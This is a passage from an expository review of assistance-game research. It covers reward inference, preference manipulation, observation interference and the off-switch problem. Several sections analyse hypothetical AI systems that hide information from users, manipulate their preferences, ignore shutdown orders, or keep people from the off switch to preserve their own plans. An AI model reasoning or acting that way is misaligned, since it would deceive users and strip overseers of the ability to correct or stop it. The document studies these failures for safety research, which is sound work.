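Here θ̃ is the inferred reward parameter and θ* the true one. D measures how far her real behaviour is from the assistant's model of it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over the states she visits. Halving D halves the bound. The constant c comes from the first assumption, log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this assumption. The second assumption is that the data would single out one θ if the model were right, which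 excludes the ambiguity in the café example.

Their experiments support the hopeful view. On three small grids, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or gave too little weight to the future. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to fly. In every case, small errors in the model went with small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real players, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. As the researchers moved the assistant's model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the assistant's estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

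The failures that Skalse and Abate describe are unlikely in these experiments, because the assistant had to infer only a single number each time, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate's strongest examples allow every possible reward function. They also object that two sets of parameters can be close together and still produce opposite rankings, as with the tea and coffee drinkers. Both sets of results can be right, and together they suggest a trade-off. A small Θ protects the assistant from slight errors about the environment, but is more likely to leave out what the person cares about.

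### Treating a stated objective as evidence

A person can also state her objective explicitly and still leave something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, expecting it to encounter dirt paths and lawns. She rewards it for reaching the target and penalises it for crossing grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function literally drives straight through the lava.

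The method assumes that Alice chose a reward function that works well in the environments she had in mind. If R is what she truly wants and R̃ is what she writes down,

P(R̃|R) ∝ exp(β V(R̃,R)),

where V(R̃,R) is the true reward, according to R, that a robot following R̃ would be expected to earn in those environments. This is the Boltzmann model again, with Alice choosing among reward functions instead of actions. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about R.

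None of Alice's environments contained lava, so no value she could have written for it would have changed the robot's behavior there. Her silence about lava is therefore not evidence of her preferences, and the robot's belief about how she values lava stays at the prior. Her penalty for grass did change the robot's route, so it is evidence that she wants the robot to keep off the grass.

Suppose the robot is sure that each square of dirt has a reward of −1, but thinks a square of lava is equally likely to have a reward of 10, 0 or −10. It can reach the target by crossing four squares of dirt and two of lava, or by going around the lava over ten squares of dirt. The reward for reaching the target is the same on both routes, so the table omits it.

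| Worth of each lava square | Through the lava | Round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 16 | −10 |
| 0 (Alice's function taken literally) | −4 | −10 |
| −10 | −24 | −10 |
| Average of the three | −4 | −10 |

As in the apprenticeship game, a robot that maximises expected reward and gets no further evidence plans with the average reward. This robot therefore still drives through the lava, despite its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a cautious planner, which chooses the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −24 for driving through the lava and −10 for going round, so the robot goes round.

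In their simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written function literally, even when the researchers replaced the terrain labels with 50 raw sensor readings, none of which stood for lava. The task was harder for every robot when the written function relied on a program that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target, because it sometimes classified lava as the target. The same method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings. The literal robot followed the sensor named in its reward function, while the cautious one headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

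The method requires the robot to know which environments Alice had in mind. If the robot wrongly believes that she considered lava, it will take her silence about it as a sign that lava is harmless. The robot's prior must also include a reasonable approximation to her true reward function, so the method can still fail when the prior leaves out her goal. For example, if the robot represents terrain only by its colour values, a weighted sum of those values will probably not describe what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also treat a designer's mistakes as random noise, though real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly, and they did not test the method with human designers.

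Caution can also reduce the reward the robot earns. If the unfamiliar terrain were gold worth 10 a square, the robot would still go around it and earn −10 instead of 16. Asking Alice would avoid this loss. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the robot ask its designer to compare reward functions, choosing the questions it expects to learn the most from. This did substantially better in new environments than the original method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward function for each environment and treats them all as evidence about one true reward. This reduced the burden on designers and improved performance, but a designer who never thinks of lava will not write a function for an environment that contains it.

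## When the person does not know her preferences or cannot see the situation

A robot that asks Alice about lava learns something useful only if she has a preference about it and knows what lava would do to the robot. CIRL assumes that the person knows θ and sees the whole state. If she doesn't know θ, she may still be discovering a fixed preference, or she may not have formed one yet. If she can't see the whole state, even an assistant that shares her goal may have a reason to hide information from her.

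### Preferences that she has yet to work out

Stuart Armstrong rejects the assumption that a person knows her own reward function. In his view, she has a collection of partial models of the world, each with clear preferences. The models are reliable only in familiar situations, because elsewhere their concepts don't correspond firmly to anything real. When she states a preference, she simplifies whichever model she has in mind at the time. Some process has to combine these models to construct her overall reward function.

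Suppose an assistant asks a woman what she really wants, and she says money and confirms that she is sure. If the assistant believes that she knows θ, it has no reason to ask again and sets out to make her as rich as possible. If it believes that her answer comes from a partial model of θ, it will check whether she would still want money without the things that usually go with it. It might ask how she would feel about a fortune that she couldn't spend, in a world where everyone despised her.

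Part of this problem fits within CIRL. If she has always cared what people think of her and just didn't mention it, the assistant took a sincere answer too literally, which is miscommunication in the sense defined earlier. The assistant could avoid it by treating her answer as evidence only about the situations she had in mind, as inverse reward design does. But if the assistant asks whether she would want a digital copy of her mind to outlive her, and none of her models covers the case, she has no definite preference to communicate. Her answer may create a preference instead of reporting one, and a different wording might have created a different one. Armstrong accepts that the attempt to combine her models may fail.

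### A person who learns by trying

Someone who has never tasted coffee can't say whether she likes it, but there may already be a fact about whether she would. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study this simpler case in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. Each option, or "arm", gives a random reward around a fixed average that the player doesn't know at first. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option in each round. The robot sees her suggestion and picks that option or another, and only she sees the reward. Together they try to keep regret low, which here means the total reward lost compared with always picking the best option.

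Suppose coffee pleases a woman on 80% of days and tea on 50%, and a drink is worth 1 if it pleases her and 0 if it doesn't. If she knew this and asked for coffee four days out of five, a robot could easily help her by making whichever drink she had asked for most often so far. Chan and colleagues prove a bound that implies its total expected regret would not exceed 1.5, however many days passed. A robot that obeyed every request would lose 0.06 a day on average, or 60 over 1,000 days.

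Now suppose she knows tea well but coffee is new to her, and she always asks for the drink with the best average so far. If her first coffee is bad, her average for coffee is 0 and she goes back to tea. A robot that assumes she knows her taste may then settle on tea for good, which gives her an average of 0.3 less a day than coffee would. A robot that knows she is learning still makes coffee now and then. Her average for coffee climbs towards 0.8, she starts asking for it, and the robot eventually follows her requests. Chan and colleagues prove that this works for anyone who most often suggests the option with the best average so far. The robot has to keep trying every option forever, but more and more rarely, and the regret per round then falls towards zero.

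The robot settles on tea because of a miscommunication. It does not know that her request is based on having had only one cup of coffee. If it did, it would treat the request as weak evidence.

A person who learns poorly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. Suppose she repeats a drink that pleased her and switches after one that didn't. Alone, she would keep drinking tea on 29% of days, however long she went on. But a robot that knows her rule can tell from each request whether she liked the last drink, so it has all her information and can use the best learning strategy. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, such a pair had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner working alone.

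How well the robot can choose depends on how much her suggestions reveal. If the robot picks a wrong option with probability at most f, her suggestions must have carried at least (1 − f) log₂N − 1 bits of information about which of the N options is best. With 16 options and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits. Simulated learners whose first five suggestions carried more information tended to have lower regret with a robot's help (a correlation of −0.82).

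Chan and colleagues also trained robots for several kinds of learner and measured how much each robot changed the total reward over 50 rounds:

| How she chooses | Robot knows her rule | Robot assumes she knows her preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best average so far, with some random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats what pleased her, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
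| Favours options she is unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five rows, a robot that ignored her learning was worse than no robot. A robot that copied her would have lost nothing, so the loss in the last row's middle column is there because the training found only approximately optimal robots. In a variant where the robot had to act or let her act, the trained robot first tried the options evenly so that she could learn about them. It then let her choose for a while, and finally stuck with what seemed to be her favourite.

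All these learners were simple programs. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan (2026) regards the failure of the robot that ignores learning as the earlier paper's main result. Chan now finds the advantage of informative choices, which the paper called surprising, pretty obvious. Chan also worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting, sees no clear way to build the idea into practical algorithms, and thinks that even a toy application with data from real people would have made the paper a lot stronger. The model considers only which drink a person gets, so such data might also show whether people put up with a robot that makes coffee when they have asked for tea.

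### Watching someone learn

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an assistant can infer about a person's preferences if it only watches her. The answer depends on what the assistant assumes about how she learns.

If the agent assumes only that the person's average regret per round falls to zero, it can discover what she likes best by guessing each time that her favourite is whatever she picked last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total regret from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than hers. But, as in the earlier case of a person who never makes a mistake, no method can reliably estimate how much she values the other options.

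The assistant can learn more if it assumes that she follows the Boltzmann model with a known β, applied to her current estimates, and that these estimates approach the truth. It can then infer the differences in value from how often she picks each option, and her early, uninformed choices matter less as the record grows. Suppose coffee is worth 1 more to her than tea and β = 1. Once she knows this, she picks coffee on 73% of days, but for the first 100 days she doesn't know which she prefers and picks each drink half the time. An assistant that applies the Boltzmann formula to her whole record will typically estimate the difference at about 0.89 after 1,000 days and 0.99 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if her total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, the assistant's total error grows only slightly faster than that, so its average error goes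 to zero.

This guarantee depends on her continuing to make mistakes after she has learned everything, and it is weak when she picks some option very rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann model describes imperfect choice rather than exploration. They leave more realistic learners to later work, along with what the assistant could gain by acting as well as watching.

### Whether preferences are the right target

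Even a person who has tried everything may have no complete ranking of her options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that some values share no common scale. In one of its examples, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good to her, adding a hundred dollars to one would make her prefer it, and it may well not. No reward function can describe her preferences, because it gives every outcome a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

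If she stays, an assistant that relies on CIRL will infer a ranking that she doesn't have. No better signal could have prevented this, since she had no ranking to communicate. In the paper's own model of human decisions, she evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The paper proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, which everyone with a stake in them should negotiate. For a personal assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant.

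The best defence of CIRL is that a good assistant still has to find out what this particular person wants. It can't work out from any standard of helpfulness whether to bring her tea or coffee. The paper itself concedes that people usually can weigh their values against each other when they buy groceries or plan a trip, and that a reward function is reasonable for such tasks, as long as the system's scope is equally narrow. CIRL would then model particular tasks within an assistant's role. This gives up on modelling everything a person values, but it still covers most of the examples in which the theory has been worked out.

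A commenter on Armstrong's post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* offers a different defence, asking how anyone can expect an AI to figure out what a person wants if she can't do so herself, and whether any other scheme handles such cases better. An assistant that allowed for missing preferences would at least have an advantage in the emigration example, because it could help the person think the decision through without assuming that she had already made it.

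### Preferences that the assistant can change

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers an assistant that works on many tasks, has a separate reward function for each instruction, and adds up the rewards over time. It would get more reward by persuading its user to give instructions that are easier to satisfy. The paper suggests building assistants that do not rank two outcomes against each other if the user gives different instructions in them, or gives them at different times. Such an assistant would still try to carry out each instruction well but would have no reason to influence the next one. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

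Armstrong's post describes the same problem within CIRL. The robot's first action may be manipulative, such as tricking the person, drugging her or exposing her to effective propaganda. If the robot manipulates her, she pursues θ′ from then on. Otherwise, she pursues θ. The robot knows this but doesn't know θ or θ′ exactly.

Suppose a woman likes jazz, and her music assistant expects to find her jazz worth 6. With a few weeks of propaganda, it could turn her into a pop fan, and it expects to find her pop worth 9. It might explain all her possible behaviour by a single preference for jazz if nobody has manipulated her and pop if somebody has. Manipulation then scores 9 instead of 6, and by the assistant's own account her preferences have not changed. But if it halves the value of everything she experiences as a pop fan, manipulation scores only 4.5 and it leaves her alone. If she always chooses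 the best option, her behaviour is the same with or without the halving, so her choices cannot show which scale is right, and whether the assistant manipulates her depends on its prior.

The assistant could instead treat jazz as her real preference and her love of pop as a distortion. To do so, it has to know which of its actions count as manipulation, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that it cannot learn this from her behaviour without further assumptions. According to another comment on the post, standard CIRL can't properly represent manipulation, since both players see the whole state and θ never changes. The model would need a hidden part of the state for the person's mind, which the assistant's actions could alter. A designer could then describe the problem, but would still have to decide whether her earlier or later preferences count.

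The person sincerely asks for jazz before the propaganda and for pop after it, and the assistant understands her both times, so communication has not failed. She may also have a definite wish not to be manipulated. Armstrong notes that her first action could convey this wish, but only if she knows about the danger and has enough signals to express it.

The robot that makes an unrequested cup of coffee raises the same question in a milder form. If the person later asks for coffee, the robot may have revealed a taste she already had or created a new one, and her requests would look the same either way. Chan and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that the value of each option never changes.

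### What an assistant may hide from someone who cannot see everything

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that both players see the state. Each player instead receives observations that may reveal only part of it. As before, only the person knows θ.

The assistant's action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given her a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if she could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, perhaps by adding random noise, but could not do the reverse. For example, a complete list is more informative than a shortened one because she can cross out entries to get the shortened list but can't recover the missing entries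 from it.

Often the assistant does best by showing her more. Suppose it tries to install a program on a remote computer, and the installation works half the time. The assistant can switch on a log that shows her the result. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the program is there and −2 if it isn't. Without the log, running the experiment would earn −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. With the log, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and earns 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing that she can't see, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes with what she observes.

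The result changes when the assistant knows something she doesn't. In one example, a woman sees a list of the available versions of a program, while only the assistant knows which are compatible with her other software. The assistant can only remove entries from the list. Suppose four of the ten versions listed are compatible. If the assistant leaves the list alone, she picks a compatible one 40% of the time. If it removes the six incompatible ones, she always does. Each removal counts as interference because she normally learns less from a shorter list. But if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the shorter list, because she can infer that the remaining versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference, if interference is defined more broadly by comparing whole policies instead of single actions.

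If the assistant could send her messages freely, it could show her the complete list and tell her which versions to avoid. Their simulated shop can show how much such messages would help. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. Suppose she sees one quality of every product and the assistant sees the other, and she always picks the product with the highest quality she can see among those the assistant has not hidden. Her choice is worth 1.33 on average if the assistant hides nothing, 1.42 if it hides the two or three products that look worst to it, and 1.33 again if it hides four. If she and the assistant could tell each other everything, the average would be 1.48.

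An assistant may also hide the truth to find out what she wants. Suppose she must choose between two computers of different brands, both with ordinary processors. She slightly prefers one brand, but she cares much more about whether a computer has a graphics processor, and the assistant doesn't know which type she prefers. Getting her favourite brand now is worth 1. Later, the assistant will choose a computer for her, and the right type will be worth 10 and the wrong type 0. If the assistant shows her the truth, she picks her favourite brand, and it learns nothing about the type. With even odds on everything it doesn't know, the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6. If it makes one of the computers look as though it has a graphics processor, it learns from her choice which type she prefers. She then gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the expected total rises to 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

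She could make this trick unnecessary by using her choice as a code, with the left computer meaning "I prefer graphics processors". That would also earn 10.5, but she would have to follow a code the two had somehow agreed on instead of her immediate preference. Letting only the assistant send messages would not remove the incentive, because she is the one with the missing information. If both can send messages freely, she can tell the assistant which type she prefers and still pick her favourite brand, for a total of 11.

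The remaining reason for interference comes from her own errors. A woman is unsure which of two settings to use for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. After reading the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4. If she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, her choices look like this:

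| What she has read | How often she picks the better setting | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual, better setting worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.994 |
| Manual, better setting worth 1 | 73.1% | 0.731 |
| Manual, average of the two | 86.5% | 3.862 |
| Summary | 98.2% | 3.928 |

The summary does better because it keeps her from learning that the choice sometimes hardly matters, which would make her careless. At β = 0.5 the manual is better, by 3.71 to 3.52, because a very erratic person gains more from knowing when the stakes are high. Free communication doesn't remove the incentive to offer the summary, since neither player has private information to share. The example depends heavily on the Boltzmann model, though. A real person who reads that one setting is slightly better will probably just use it. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual's length and complexity would lead to mistakes,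 which is a more convincing reason to offer a summary. Their calculation doesn't include length or complexity, however.

Interference does not give the assistant a false belief about her preferences in any of these examples, so it is not miscommunication in the defined sense. The fake graphics processor makes the assistant's belief more accurate, though it gives her a false belief if she takes what she sees at face value. But her limited view can cause miscommunication in other ways. If she picks an incompatible version from the complete list, an assistant that assumes she knew it was incompatible will conclude that she doesn't care whether the program works.

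A chat window also does not guarantee the free communication that the theorems require. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text messages, because messages take time and effort, and the person and the assistant will sometimes fail to understand each other.

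## Whether correction can repair a misunderstanding

An assistant that has misread a person may do little harm if she notices in time and it lets her stop it, but it might not let her. Russell has pointed out that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. The hope behind CIRL is that an assistant that is unsure what a person wants will take her attempt to stop it as evidence that its plan is bad, and so will comply.

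### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) states this hope as a theorem about a small game. For example, a gardening robot might be deciding whether to fell an old pear tree. Felling it is worth U to the tree's owner, who knows U, while the robot has only a belief about U. The robot can fell the tree without asking, which earns U, or switch itself off, which earns 0. It can also defer by announcing its plan and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.

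If she judges correctly, she allows the plan when U is above 0 and stops it when U is below 0, so deferring earns max(U,0). In every possible case, this is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as the average of either:

E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0).

The right-hand side is the most the robot can expect without her. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, even if it is very confident that the plan is good. Say it thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants more light in the garden, so that U = 10, and a 40% chance that she loves the tree, so that U = −20. Felling the tree is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will stop the robot if she loves the tree.

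The argument works only because the owner's decision depends on U. If lightning might switch the robot off, the robot would learn nothing about U from a strike and would have good reason to protect itself. The owner must also know everything relevant to the decision that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that otherwise the best joint plan may have the robot sometimes act without asking, even if the owner is perfectly rational.

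### A misled robot and a fallible owner

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer to a human. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch, because the car has a good estimate of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it.

Suppose the owner of the tree gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, whichever answer is right, and the robot knows this. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8, which is still better than the alternatives. Now suppose that she complained about the fallen pears last autumn. The robot took this to mean that she wanted to get rid of the tree, and raised its probability that U = 10 to 0.98.

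| Robot's belief that U = 10 | How often she judges correctly | Felling the tree | Switching off | Deferring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | Always | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 70% of the time | −2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.98 | Always | 9.4 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 0.98 | 70% of the time | 9.4 | 0 | 6.74 |

In the last row, the robot fells the tree without asking. If she loves the tree, she loses 20, whereas she would have lost 6 on average had the robot deferred. This outcome requires both her mistakes and the robot's misplaced confidence. With an owner who errs 30% of the time, this robot defers only when its belief lies between about 46% and 82%. Without asking, it switches itself off below that range and goes ahead above it.

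Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows the plan, π′ the slope of π, and C the event that she overrules the robot's own best guess. The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

The first term is what the robot gains because the human is more likely to allow better plans. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. A misunderstanding that makes the robot more confident of a good result lowers σ² and raises |μ|, and both changes favour overriding her.

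This suggests making robots less sure of themselves, but only as far as their evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justified deferred more and achieved less, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. Some uncertainty is still necessary when people make mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a robot that learns a cook's taste in risotto from her choices between recipes, some of which she can hardly tell apart. In this model, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

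### How many times she has to say no

The misled robot gardener can still learn from its owner if she sees it fetch the saw and shouts "no". In the robot's model, she says "no" 30% of the time when felling is good and 70% of the time when it is bad, so each "no" multiplies the odds in favour of felling by 3/7. The odds start at 49 to 1. One "no" lowers them to 21 to 1, a belief of about 95%, and the robot keeps sawing. It should stop once its belief falls below 2/3, which happens after the fourth "no".

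Correction can therefore undo a false belief as long as she has enough chances to object before the tree is down and the robot gives the truth some probability. If its belief had been exactly 1, no number of objections would have changed it. The calculation also assumes that her four answers are independent. If the robot thinks she is repeating one mistake, it learns nothing new from the second "no" and the odds stay at 21 to 1.

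### When the truth has no probability

A programmer can accidentally exclude the true values of a robot's actions from the possibilities it considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten is mistakenly programmed with a plus sign instead of the minus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Because both values exceed 1, it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends.

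Before the faulty robot does the damage, she orders it to shut down, which is worth 0. The robot may be quite unsure about θ, but carrying on is worth at least 2 under every θ it considers. It can explain her order only as a mistake, so it ignores her. She loses 50 when θ is 1, which happens in 5% of all games. This loss averages 2.5 per game, and she can't gain more than 2 in any game, so the robots do her more harm than good.

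The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the robot's beliefs about her reward are sound. Carey argues that an off switch is for situations where everything else has failed, including that assumption. A wrong prior or discount factor could remove the incentive to obey in the same way.

A robot's model can also rule out a person's true preferences in a less obvious way, by omitting something she cares about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders and can carry out or disobey each one. If its model is right, a robot that infers her preferences from her orders and acts on its best estimate never does worse on average than one that simply obeys. It does better unless she is perfectly rational, in which case the two behave identically. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot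 can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are best for her.

Leaving out a feature can reverse this result. Imagine an assistant that books trains by scoring them on a weighted sum of cheapness and speed. One train is cheap and fast, another is average on both counts, and the last is expensive and slow by the same margins. A traveller orders the average one because it has a quiet carriage. No weights make the average train the best, so the assistant will never book it, however often she asks. The assistant could have made sense of her first order if its score had included quietness.

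In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some earned less than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary, but still learned to do better than one that always obeyed. Giving a robot too many features is therefore safer than giving it too few.

A robot can sometimes detect that its list of features is incomplete. Milli and colleagues consider a robot that estimates a person's preferences by choosing the θ that makes her orders most probable, without using a prior. If its features are complete, this robot should almost always choose to follow the first order it receives. It can therefore obey every order during a trial period while checking whether it would have chosen to follow each one if it had come first. If the answer is often no, the robot is probably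 missing features and should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot earned more reward than a robot without the check when features were missing, and the same amount when none were.

On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a robot with missing features as "confidently wrong", and said that how obedient a robot should be depends on how well its designers have identified what matters. Designers may have done this well enough for a self-driving car, which shouldn't wait for instructions from a passenger who has not been watching the road. In less familiar settings he favours general obedience, at least for a long initial period. He also warned that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here, because an order that looks irrational may reflect a feature the robot is missing.

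### Corrections that are themselves misread

An assistant can misunderstand a correction just as it can any other signal. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that may mishear "yes" as "no" or the reverse. It is deciding whether to book a hotel that is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth only 40.5 even if the assistant always hears the user correctly, because the user's veto prevents only small and unlikely losses. With a chance e of mishearing, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so the assistant does better not to ask once e exceeds about 1.2%. If the range were −40 to 60 instead, asking would remain better up to an error rate of about 31%.

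The off-switch result is modelled on a theorem about the value of information, and Neth adds that this theorem assumes an agent that is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that thinks it might update wrongly can have good reason to refuse free information.

An assistant can also hear a correction accurately and still misinterpret it. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, describe an assistant that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she begs for chocolate, it decides she has a bias against admitting to such a plain taste. If it thinks people who love vanilla ask for chocolate as often as people who prefer chocolate, her request does not change its belief.

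A robot with the wrong model of a person can even take a correction as encouragement. If the gardening robot had believed that its owner politely refuses 70% of the favours she would like and only 30% of those she would hate, her first "no" would have raised the odds in favour of felling from 49:1 to about 114:1. Repeating it would have raised them further.

Carey shows that Milli and colleagues' trial period can fail when the robot misreads a correction. In Carey's example, a person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's software records both as the same action. During the trial the robot predicts her choices perfectly, so it concludes that its model is sound. It then starts acting for itself and performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot passes the trial but will never obey an order to stop.

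### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot's only source of information about U is the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might do best to disable the switch, learn what it could, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases a general objection on a similar point and calls it the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and records an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley is CHAI.

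Suppose a powerful assistant has narrowed a person's wishes down to two equally likely candidates. Pursuing the right one is worth 10 and pursuing the wrong one is worth nothing, so guessing has an expected value of 5. If she switches the assistant off and does the work herself, the result is worth 7. Letting her do so is better than guessing, but the assistant can expect 10 if it keeps her away from the switch, studies her until it knows which candidate is right, and then acts. Its only reason to let her decide was that she knew something it didn't, and it can learn this without giving up control. Yudkowsky adds that the assistant need not reach certainty. It will stop investigating when it expects no further evidence to be worth the effort, and because it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself from the start.

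This would do no harm if the correct goal were among the candidates, but in the article's illustration it is not. An AI is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It asks for their favourite colour, and once they answer "red", it has no reason to consult them again.

Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. If the prior left out the true goal but included one that was 0.1% different, he said, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. He also argued that an assistant would ask before it "kept observing" if observing might do harm, for instance if it was blocking a railway line. Hadfield-Menell similarly said on AXRP that an off switch is unnecessary if the inference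 was set up correctly and the uncertainty has really gone. He added that an assistant would always have more to learn about a person whose preferences drift.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to set up the inference correctly. In his view, any learning rule people can now state would settle on values far from human ones once it had used all the evidence. A perfect rule would produce an AI that never needed correcting, which is different from one that accepts correction, because if the programmers had left out a single line, the AI would not let them add it.

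Both sides accept that confidence is harmless in an assistant whose model is correct and dangerous in one whose model is wrong and can't be corrected. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* identifies the crux as whether an AI could end up with such an uncorrectable model. Russell's 0.1% measures how much people would lose. Skalse and Abate's worst cases, in which a far smaller error causes a large loss, give Yudkowsky some support, but he offered no proof that every available rule would fail. A household assistant with a few well-understood tasks might come close enough to a correct model. Yudkowsky's argument does establish that deference based on uncertainty fades as the assistant learns, whether it is approaching the person's real wishes or a mistake.

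### Obedience that does not depend on the estimate

Carey's alternative is to make the robot obey a shutdown order whatever it believes about the person's preferences. In the game with the sign error, this works at first. The person recommends the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. She earns 1 from each sound robot and 0 from each faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

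The faulty robot knows about the built-in command, though, and if it can reach its goal by a route on which she can't give the order, it does. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't solve the problem. In Carey's example, a large reward also makes the robots that aren't faulty shut down. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have expected leaves it almost indifferent between shutting down and continuing, so a trivial gain, such as being able to reuse the parts of the shutdown mechanism, is enough to make it avoid the button. Carey therefore proposes a small shutdown module that programmers can verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong, and that the system has a slight incentive to keep. Carey thinks such a design is feasible within CIRL but does not supply one.

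Unconditional obedience also has drawbacks, since a module that always obeys would also obey a toddler. Freedman and Gleave point out that a robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be practically useless. They also show that a robot may refuse to shut down for harmless reasons. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds in which to act, action a is worth −1 a round, and action b is worth 1. It proposes a, and the person switches it off. If there were only one round, it should comply, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, do nothing for the moment, and then propose b. Letting the person also answer "wait" restores obedience, because "off" then means that the robot has nothing useful left to do.

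From such cases, Freedman and Gleave suggest that obedience may fail gracefully, since their disobedient robots typically pause or look for more information and are unlikely to do what the person has just forbidden. But those robots understand what her answers mean, and her real preferences are among the possibilities they consider. Carey's faulty robot has neither advantage when dealing with its own programming error, and it carries out the action that the person ordered it to stop.

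## Building assistants that ask, infer and follow instructions

A correction comes after the assistant has proposed or done something wrong. An assistant can avoid some of these mistakes by asking first, but it has to decide which questions are worth asking and what to do until it gets an answer.

### Learning and acting in one plan

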